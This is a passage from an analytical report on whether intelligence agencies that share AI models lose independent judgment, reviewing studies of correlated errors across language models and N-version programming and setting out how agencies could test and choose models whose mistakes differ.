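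A dissent can then make the majority more believable. If four agencies say "yes" and one says "no," they cannot all be repeating the model, so the reader knows they judged independently. The "no" cancels one "yes," leaving three, for a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and a probability of 98%, compared with 84% when all five agree.

This reversal depends on the agencies repeating the model's answer on the same questions. If each agency instead decides separately whether to repeat it, still 60% of the time, a unanimous "yes" is worth a factor of about 18 and a four-to-one vote only about 3.4. An assessor therefore needs to know both how often each agency uses the model and whether the agencies rely on it for the same judgments.

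### When a more accurate shared model is worth the loss of independence

So far we have assumed that the shared model is no more accurate than a single agency. If it were much more accurate, agencies might reasonably give up some independence to use it. Suppose the model is wrong only 5% of the time, while five independent agencies are each wrong 20% of the time and decide by majority vote. At least three of the five will be wrong, making the majority wrong, 5.8% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, the shared model would make 50 mistakes on average and the majority would make 58.

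The shared model is slightly more accurate than the independent majority. But when that majority is wrong, at least one agency dissents in more than 99% of cases, whereas all five agencies repeat any mistake the shared model makes.

A dissent is a weak warning by itself, because independent agencies disagree about 67% of the time, usually when the majority is right. The size of the split is more informative:

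| Vote | Questions per 1,000 | Majority wrong | Share of these votes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 328 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 4–1 | 416 | 6.4 | 1.5% |
| 3–2 | 256 | 51.2 | 20% |

Reviewing only the 3–2 votes would cover about a quarter of the questions and 88% of the majority's mistakes. The majority would already be right in four out of five of these reviews. But reviewers would have 51 mistakes to find, and to match the shared model's accuracy they would need to correct only about eight more than they introduced. Agencies that share the model vote 5–0 every time, so reviewers can't use the votes to find its 50 mistakes.

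How much this matters depends on how reviewers and policymakers respond. In 2002, two agencies dissented about the aluminum tubes, and the majority kept its position. If a warning changes nothing, it can't make up for even a small loss of accuracy.

Accuracy should take priority when judgments are numerous, mistakes are easy to reverse and nobody has time for reviews, as when sorting thousands of public news reports by topic. It should take priority in more cases if the model is far more accurate than the agencies. A model wrong 1% of the time would make ten mistakes per 1,000 questions. To match it, reviewers of the 3–2 votes would have to correct 48 of the 51 mistakes in those votes without introducing any new ones.

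Warning of a possible mistake should take priority over a lower error rate when a mistake could be disastrous and the reader can respond to doubt by collecting more evidence, delaying or preparing for both outcomes. An estimate used to decide on war meets both conditions. Suppose that only a 3–2 vote counts as a warning. Ignoring the burden of reviews, the independent agencies do better than the model with the 5% error rate once a mistake without a warning is about 1.2 times as harmful as a mistake with one. For a decision about war, the ratio could be far higher.

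These comparisons assume that everyone knows how accurate the model is. Kohli's results support the case for accuracy, because the best single model roughly matched or beat a majority vote of all nine. But Kohli could identify the best model only because the correct answers were available. An agency may wait years to learn whether an estimate was right, or may never learn, and a model that is wrong 5% of the time on past questions may do worse on questions about a new kind of weapon.

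Agencies can also combine the two approaches. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that one system built from many different algorithms can perform at least as well as the algorithms used separately, and often better. In the example, the five agencies could judge independently and use the more accurate model to settle only the 3–2 votes. If the model's errors are unrelated to theirs, the combination is wrong about 2% of the time, compared with 5% for the model alone and 5.8% for the majority vote. Readers would still need to see how the agencies had voted, because a single combined answer would hide the warning given by a split vote. The agencies would also have to reach their judgments before seeing the model's.

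### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Even if separate judgments are better for the government, each agency may have good reason to adopt the shared model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyzed a similar conflict in hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* and proved that competing firms can each be right to choose a more accurate algorithm, yet all end up worse off than if none had used it.

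In the paper's main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The human evaluators are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The firms pick in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks first hires the algorithm's top candidate and the other hires its second.

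The theorem requires that more accurate rankings produce better choices, and it adds two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. As a result, the firm that picks second would rather have its own ranking than a copy of its rival's.
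- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that picks second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to remain.

Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, although both would do better if both used human evaluators. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the humans, a firm whose rival uses it would rather have its own human evaluator. As the algorithm improves, that firm reaches a point where it does equally well with either. It would do better than this with its own evaluator if its rival also used one, because the competition would be weaker. Both firms would therefore gain by giving up the algorithm together. This is still true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, but then neither firm will give it up alone.

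The two conditions don't always hold. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that they hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, whatever the candidates' quality. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard one, sharing the algorithm does no harm, and firms should use the best ranking available. The losses in their worked examples are also small. The total value of the people hired falls by about 4% in an example with three candidates, and each firm's result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms.

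*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later put a limit on the loss. When firms choose for themselves, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable. This holds for any number of firms, provided that no candidate has negative value and that rankings are more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The result is only partly reassuring, because losing half the value can still be a large loss.

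The hiring theorem does not transfer directly to intelligence, because only one firm can hire each candidate, while two agencies can both reach the right answer about a missile program. If each agency's accuracy were all that mattered, they should all adopt the better model. Choosing which leads to investigate is the closest match to hiring. If two agencies with few analysts take their leads from the same ranking, both may miss a valuable lead that the model puts near the bottom.

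For joint estimates, the conflict arises because each agency looks after its own accuracy while the government relies on the combined judgment. Return to the five agencies that are each wrong 20% of the time, and offer them a shared model that is wrong 10% of the time. Any agency that adopts it halves its own error rate. If the model's errors are unrelated to those of the agencies that don't use it, the majority's error rate changes as follows:

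| Agencies that repeat the shared model | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| One | 4.3% |
| Two | 5.6% |
| Three or more | 10% |

The first agency to adopt the model improves both its own work and the joint estimate. The second undoes most of the gain in the joint estimate. Once a third adopts it, the model determines three of the five votes, and the other two agencies can no longer outvote it. The same problem arises with any shared model that is wrong between 5.8% and 20% of the time. It makes each agency more accurate, but if all five repeat its answers, their joint judgment gets worse. No agency would notice this by tracking its own performance. Unlike the firms in the theorem, the agencies serve one government, which could tell some of them to use a different model or none.

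## Testing whether models from different developers fail together

An agency that switches to another developer's model may still make the same mistakes as other agencies, because developers often train on much of the same public text. Researchers have tested for shared mistakes by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

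Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models on a common set of multiple-choice questions. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, and those on Stanford's Helm leaderboard have four. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

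| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both erred | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choices among wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that agreed more than expected | 100% | 97.5% |

If two agencies used a typical pair of Helm models and both models were wrong, they would give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error. Some pairs agreed much more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An assessor who relied on company names would have treated the two models as independent.

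Kim and colleagues also estimated which features make a pair of models more alike, holding the other features constant. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture (the model's underlying design) raised it by 7.6. On Helm, where information on architecture was incomplete, coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2.2 points.

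Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average were estimated to agree on wrong answers about 14 points more often than an average pair. On Hugging Face, the increase was about 5 points. Agencies will usually want the most accurate model from each developer, but those are the models most likely to agree on wrong answers.

A third test involved judgment instead of exam questions. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. They treated the gap between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. But if the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model would seem too generous, so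 part of the correlation may come from the human ratings. The same problem would arise with any intelligence judgment whose "correct" answer is an opinion.

The leaderboard figures also have a weakness, because random choice is a low standard for comparison. Exam writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer. Suppose people or models who miss a four-option question choose the tempting answer 70% of the time and each of the other two wrong answers 15% of the time. Two of them would then pick the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time even if they erred independently, which is not far below Helm's 60%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth than others.

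The measure also doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always match. For those, an assessor has to count how often both models are wrong and compare that with how often they would both be wrong if their errors were independent, given each model's accuracy.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that makes this comparison. It starts with how often two models agree and subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

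similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A result of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 84% of the time, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. For equally accurate models on yes-or-no questions, this equals the correlation between their errors.

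The full measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. A model that assigns 51% to "yes" and one that assigns 51% to "no" therefore score as almost alike, although their final answers differ.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. Their similarity measure, CAPA, already adjusts for accuracy, so the trend isn't simply a result of better models being right more often.

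The researchers also had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being marked. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. An agency that drafts with one model and checks with another could therefore approve mistakes that both make, even if it buys them from different companies.

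### Forecasts of world events

Intelligence estimates often resemble forecasts more than exam answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Study 1, the correlation between the errors of any two models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models were equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, while the formula for the effective number of judgments gives 1.2.

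That correlation is much weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it appears. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors subtract the same outcome, which pushes them in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who say 50% to every question, without judging any of them, will both have an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors will correlate perfectly.

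More realistic forecasters have the same problem. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters each give an average probability of 60% to those that do and 40% to those that don't. Their forecasts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the variations are unrelated. The part of the error that they share has a variance of 0.4², or 0.16, and each forecaster's own part has a variance of 0.2², or 0.04. Their error correlation is:

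0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8

These two forecasters share only their caution, yet their correlation is slightly higher than the one Spiro found. They are also about as accurate as the models. Their Brier score (the average squared error of a forecast, where lower is better) would be 0.20, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models.

As with yes-or-no answers, an assessor can avoid the problem by comparing forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In the example, the correlation within each group would be zero. If the forecasts from Spiro's models were still highly correlated within each group, that would be much better evidence that the models misjudge the same events.

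Spiro also compared the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, not from people answering these 568 questions. A fair comparison would apply the same formula to individual Metaculus forecasters, whose errors would also be calculated from the same outcomes.

The models' training data may have included some of the answers, because the models made their forecasts in 2025 and some questions had resolved as early as 2019. Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the mean correlation was 0.78. This filter would miss a question whose answer was in the training data of only one or two of the models.

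Spiro also found, independently of the correlation, that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. On 109 geopolitical questions, their average forecast was about 7 points too high. Metaculus users were also about 7 points too high on the 90 of those questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release. The models and people shared this bias, so replacing the model with an analyst might not have removed it. Spiro separately looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' biases and did not detect any.

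### How much of the agreement comes from hard questions

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose two models never miss an easy question, and each independently misses 40% of the hard ones. If half of 100 questions are hard, each model gets 20 wrong. Difficulty alone makes them both wrong on 8 questions, twice the 4 expected from their overall accuracy, and gives their errors a correlation of 0.25.

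Jo and colleagues reanalyzed data from the two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that difficulty explained much of the apparent excess agreement. After this adjustment, some of the correlations became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the same models it is testing. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which hardly seemed correlated when analyzed alone. The models' shared mistakes became visible as the researchers added models from other companies.

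The choice of baseline matters just as much. A baseline describes how often independent models would agree, and it can allow for accuracy, difficulty, subject specialization or other factors. Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, even if the models are not independent. They therefore argue that researchers should decide in advance which causes of agreement to treat as normal, and check whether their conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

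The researchers concluded that some monoculture exists on the Hugging Face leaderboard, because models there formed two clusters that matched their makers and model families better than their accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. They could not tell whether the same was true of the Helm leaderboard, where the models may be too alike for researchers to identify what they share.

Goel and colleagues had argued that difficulty was not a major cause, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The two findings are partly compatible, because models can be about equally similar on easy and hard sets of questions while still failing on the same individual questions within each set.

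Human analysts can help an agency find out whether a question would have been too hard for any judge, because they provide a measure of difficulty that does not come from the models.

### Results from newer models

Many of the models in these tests are now old. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Goel and colleagues used open models from the same period, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Spiro's tests included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most newer studies also find that models fail together, but they disagree about how much it helps to use models from different developers.

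*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of general questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Using models from different developers therefore reduced the correlation only slightly.

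Chen also expanded the test to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate Chen calculated from the correlations between pairs of models. Those correlations can't determine how often a larger group fails together. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time and no pair's errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from none to a quarter of the questions. An agency with three or more models should therefore directly count how often they all fail together.

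The format of the questions mattered too. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, at least one model was right on every question. Without them, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 (13%), though the sample is small and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. The models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer to those 10 questions, since models that write their own answers can be wrong in different ways. Analysts usually ask open questions, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all the available models fail.

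Kohli found that all nine models tested were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong together on fewer than one. About half of the wrong answers on those 51 items were the label "contradiction." A shared tendency like this could matter to an agency that uses models to look for conflicts between intelligence reports.

Using a different model helps more clearly when the task is to estimate a quantity. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.91 between repeated estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models. Two estimates from the same model would therefore be worth 1.05 independent estimates, and two from different models would be worth 1.26. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other models. The paper tested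 small models, so the figures may not apply to frontier models.

A lower correlation does not always mean many fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They explain that shared mistakes depend on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation:

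both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A second model whose errors are less correlated with the first's but more frequent can leave an agency with as many shared mistakes as before.

Some pairs of frontier models may, however, be nearly independent on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Most models' scores were strongly correlated, but Claude's and Gemini's had a correlation of only 0.12, or 0.09 after adjusting for the difficulty of each question. With only 62 tasks, though, a measured correlation of 0.12 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36.

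*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) describes the newer test that most resembles intelligence work. Four Claude models and two Qwen models answered 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For pairs of one Claude and one Qwen model, the correlation between squared errors was 0.32 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.53 on those resolved after June 2025. For pairs of Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. The later events were less likely to be in Claude's training data, so these models may agree more when they cannot draw the answer from training data.

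However, squaring the errors does not remove the problem with Spiro's measure. Two models that forecast 30% for every event will both have small squared errors when an event does not happen and large ones when it does. Li and colleagues suggest that the models they studied were hedging in the same way.

Only 34 of the later questions were about geopolitics, and the paper does not give correlations for them separately. On those 34, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best Brier score of the six models, at 0.10, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the worst, at 0.23. Either a new version of a model can behave very differently on such questions, or 34 questions are too few to tell. No public test appears to measure how often frontier models from 2026 share wrong answers on intelligence judgments.

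### How an agency could run its own test

Agencies could fill this gap with their own past judgments. Before running any model, the assessor should fix a rule for choosing them, such as taking every forecast with a clear outcome from one year's finished assessments. Choosing famous failures would exaggerate the problem, because a judgment often becomes famous when everyone gets it wrong. The assessor then needs to turn each judgment into a question with a deadline and a fixed set of answers, such as "Will the country test a missile before June 30?"

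Two people who haven't seen the models' answers should separately decide what the outcome was. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answered correctly will seem to have made the same mistake. An audit of the numerical questions in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of them for possible errors in the key, but removing those questions changed the shared error only slightly.

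The models must not have access to the outcomes. The assessor should prefer events resolved after all the models' training data ended, and leave a margin because developers don't always publish exact cutoff dates. Agencies have an advantage over academic researchers because some of the outcomes they know about never became public. Each model should receive the reports that analysts had at the time, without internet access or the agency's own conclusion.

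Every model should get the same documents and instructions, in separate sessions. The assessor should run each model several times with slightly different wording and record its answer, probability and main reason. Repeated runs of one model show how alike two agencies' answers would be if they shared it. A second developer's model is useful as a check to the extent that it avoids the first model's errors more often than another run of the first model would.

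The next step is to calculate each model's error rate and count the questions that both models in each pair got wrong. For questions with more than two possible answers, the assessor should separately count how often both models gave the same wrong answer. If the models gave probabilities, the assessor should compare them separately for events that happened and events that didn't, as described above.

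Human analysts should answer the same questions from the same documents, without AI. Analysts who remember the outcomes can't do this fairly, so the best evidence is what each agency wrote at the time, before the agencies coordinated their judgments. If those records don't exist, analysts who have never worked on the subject could take the test. In an invented example with 200 yes-or-no questions, every model and analyst is wrong on 40, so any two whose errors are independent would both be wrong on about 8.

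| Pair | Both wrong | Error correlation | Mistakes of the first judge that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, run twice | 36 | 0.88 | 4 of 40 |
| Model X and Model Y | 20 | 0.38 | 20 of 40 |
| Two analysts | 14 | 0.19 | 26 of 40 |
| Model X and an analyst | 12 | 0.13 | 28 of 40 |

In this example, adding Model Y exposes many more of Model X's mistakes than running Model X again, but an analyst working without AI exposes the most. The assessor should repeat the calculation separately for easy and hard questions, sorted by the analysts' error rates. If the correlation between the models' errors disappears within each group, question difficulty is the likely cause.

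The report should give a range for each result, because the counts are small. Twenty shared mistakes in 200 questions is a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 15%. That interval is too narrow if many of the questions concern the same missile program, since one misunderstanding could produce several mistakes. To allow for this, the assessor can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results to estimate how much the rate varies. Each sample would be drawn by whole topic instead of by single question.

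Two hundred questions are too few to show reliably whether the two models fail together more often than the two analysts. Suppose all four failed on 8 questions, only the two models shared another 12 failures, and only the two analysts shared another 6. If both pairs were equally likely to fail together, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. The agency would need roughly 750 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. But 200 questions are enough to show that Model Y is a better check on Model X than a second run of Model X.

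For judgments that never get a clear outcome, Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no answer key. The assessor asks each model about a statement and its opposite in separate sessions, for example that a country has restarted a reactor and that it has not. If two models accept both statements, they share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is false. The check gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for models' tendency to say yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, depending on the data.

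## Choosing a mix of models whose mistakes differ

Model mixing means deliberately using models from different developers, either to answer the same question or so that different agencies rely on different models. It exposes mistakes only if the models make different ones, and building them separately doesn't ensure that. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program for the same task and the finished programs vote on each result. The method works best if the teams make unrelated mistakes.

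### Why separately built systems fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input, let θ be the share of all programmers whose program would get it wrong. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

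chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term, the product of the two failure rates, is the chance of a double failure if the programs were independent. The variance is the additional chance of a double failure, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the earlier example of two models that missed only hard questions, the variance is 0.04, so they fail together 8% of the time instead of 4%.

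Very reliable programs can depart even further from independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Two programs would both fail on about 6 inputs per million, roughly 145 times as often as if they failed independently. Engineers would need 17 programs to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, whereas 5 would be enough if the programs failed independently.

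Adding voters can also make the result worse, because a larger group is more likely to produce a wrong majority on any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong. In another example, seven programs did better than any larger number.

The formula treats all programmers as one population. If two developers train models differently, their models may have difficulty with different questions, and the covariance between the developers' values of θ then replaces the variance. The covariance is low when one developer's models do well on the questions the other's models tend to get wrong, and it can be negative. An agency choosing a second model wants one whose covariance with its first is low.

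*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before it ran on a million more.

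Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may catch individual slips but miss misconceptions that many people share. They cautioned that they had studied only one application, and that redundancy could still help, though less than engineers had assumed.

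In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment using AI models from several developers to write programs in three languages. Of the programs that passed the acceptance tests, 48 in all, two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many of the programs had the same geometric mistake: they drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

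Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but a single program had produced more than half of all the failures, and almost any two partners could outvote it. Voting removed the individual mistakes but not the shared one. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 tests on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group.

### Where language models get the same mistakes

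Developers train models on much of the same public internet, and Spiro suggests this is one reason the models' forecasts are correlated. Large training datasets contain many factual errors that models can repeat, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), although later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. Later training is less likely to correct a false claim about an obscure missile factory than a popular conspiracy theory, because few testers would recognize the error.

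Some developers also train models on the outputs of another company's model. The new model can then inherit the older one's mistakes along with its skills, even if the two developers collected different training text.

Preference tuning is another possible cause. Developers train a model to favor answers that people or other models have rated highly. If different developers give raters similar instructions, their models may learn similar habits, such as hedging in the same places or accepting a doubtful premise in a question. Spiro proposed this explanation but did not test it.

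Models can also receive the same bad evidence. A hostile government could plant a false story on several websites, where search tools attached to any developer's model might find it. Changing the model would do little to help, so an agency would have to vary the documents or check where they came from.

The wording of a question can also mislead every model. Some of the failures in the experiment by Ron and colleagues occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure angles. If several agencies copy a question that assumes a weapons program exists, their models may all start from that assumption, so each agency should write its own version of the question.

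### What ten copies of one model are worth

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much independent judgment extra copies of a model add. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible answers, and the price combines their judgments. The researchers had ten copies of a small Llama model trade on questions with two possible answers. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

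The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy working alone was right 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Using anywhere from 5 to 40 copies made no clear difference either.

Copies in the market could see the price, so they might have followed one another. But Begin and colleagues also had four models answer separately, outside the market. In that test, the average error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

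Agencies are more likely to split among a few models. If five agencies used one model and five used another, the average correlation over all pairs would be 0.52, and the ten would be equivalent to only 1.75 independent forecasters. Adding agencies to either group would barely raise that number.

The correlation between copies of Tulu 3, an open model, rose after preference tuning, in which its developer trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It went from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. In another pair of models with the same starting weights, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the starting model was right only 54% of the time, close to chance, so its errors may have been partly random.

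These comparisons are good evidence that preference tuning makes copies of one model more alike, but much weaker evidence that it does the same to different developers' models, because each correlation compares a model with itself. A model that answers more consistently will repeat both its correct answers and its mistakes, whatever other developers do.

Begin and colleagues also tried simpler ways to vary the copies. Giving them different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, close to the 0.40 between different models, with no apparent loss of accuracy. Making the copies' answers much more random cut it to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%.

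Role prompts would be an attractive alternative to buying a second model, but they may not work on other tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the prompt made almost no difference to which tests a model's programs failed. The market experiment used small models and questions about common misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the correlations. An agency should test role prompts on its own questions before relying on them.

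### How to select a second model

The choice of models to combine matters more than the number of different models. Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, then compared the benefit of voting among the programs with the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the expected benefit, and groups from different models achieved 44%. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59%. Some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing from voting.

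An agency can start with the results of a test on its own past judgments and set a minimum accuracy for any model it pairs with its main model. The minimum should reflect how many false alarms reviewers can handle, since a weak model will often disagree with a correct judgment. The agency then ranks the remaining candidates by how often each is wrong on the same questions as the main model.

In this invented example, the main model, X, gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. The agency requires a second model, used alongside X, to be at least 85% accurate. Reviewers look at every question on which the two models disagree and settle 80% of them correctly.

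| Partner | Partner wrong | Both wrong | Error correlation with X | Disagreements | Mistakes left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 90 | 60 | 0.59 | 70 | 74 |
| Z | 120 | 30 | 0.18 | 160 | 62 |
| W | 300 | 25 | −0.04 | 350 | 95 |

Y is the most accurate model, but Z is the better model to pair with X because it exposes 70 of X's mistakes, while Y exposes only 40. W shares the fewest mistakes with X and has the lowest correlation, but it is below the minimum accuracy. W is wrong in 275 of its 350 disagreements with X, and reviewing all 350 would leave almost as many errors as using X alone.

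Z's advantage depends on how accurately reviewers settle disagreements. If they settled more than a third wrongly, the extra disagreements would do more harm than good, and Y would be the better choice. An agency with few experts on a subject may therefore need to set a higher minimum accuracy for its models.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a more general reason to choose models whose mistakes differ. The most accurate models would make the best group if their errors were independent, but when errors are correlated, a less accurate model can add more information than a more accurate one. In one example, a group averaging 72% accuracy answered a question correctly while a group averaging 81% answered it incorrectly, because nearly all the models in the second group shared the same pattern of errors.

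If two candidates have similar results, the agency should choose the one whose data and training differ more from the main model's. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* likewise recommends evaluators with different training histories. Besides tracing each model's origins, the agency can ask what text the developer trained it on, who rated the answers for preference tuning, and what instructions those raters received.

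A developer may describe only the last stages of training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about training data, argues that describing these stages cannot replace explaining how the developer built the base model. The agency could require fuller disclosure in the contract.

Test results should usually count for more than the developer's account of how a model was trained. Two models that often fail together are a poor pair, even if they supposedly have nothing in common. Training history matters most for subjects that the test did not cover. A shared base model is a reason for doubt even when a test finds few shared mistakes, because both models may have inherited the same blind spot, for example about a new kind of weapon.

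The assessor should also read the reasons given for the models' answers, since different wrong answers can come from the same mistake. On one programming problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, but most came from the same mistaken approach. Two models' intelligence assessments could likewise give different dates for a missile test even though both rest on the same wrong idea of how the country prepares for one.

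Finally, the agency should confirm its choice on new questions, because the winner among many candidates will often have been lucky, especially on a small test. With 200 questions instead of 1,000, Y would share about 12 mistakes with X, and Z about 6, a gap too small to rely on. The agency should repeat the test whenever either developer releases a new version.

### What training models separately can guarantee

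Agencies could also try to create variety by training or tuning one model several times. Cohen and colleagues studied whether and when a developer with a single set of training data could produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

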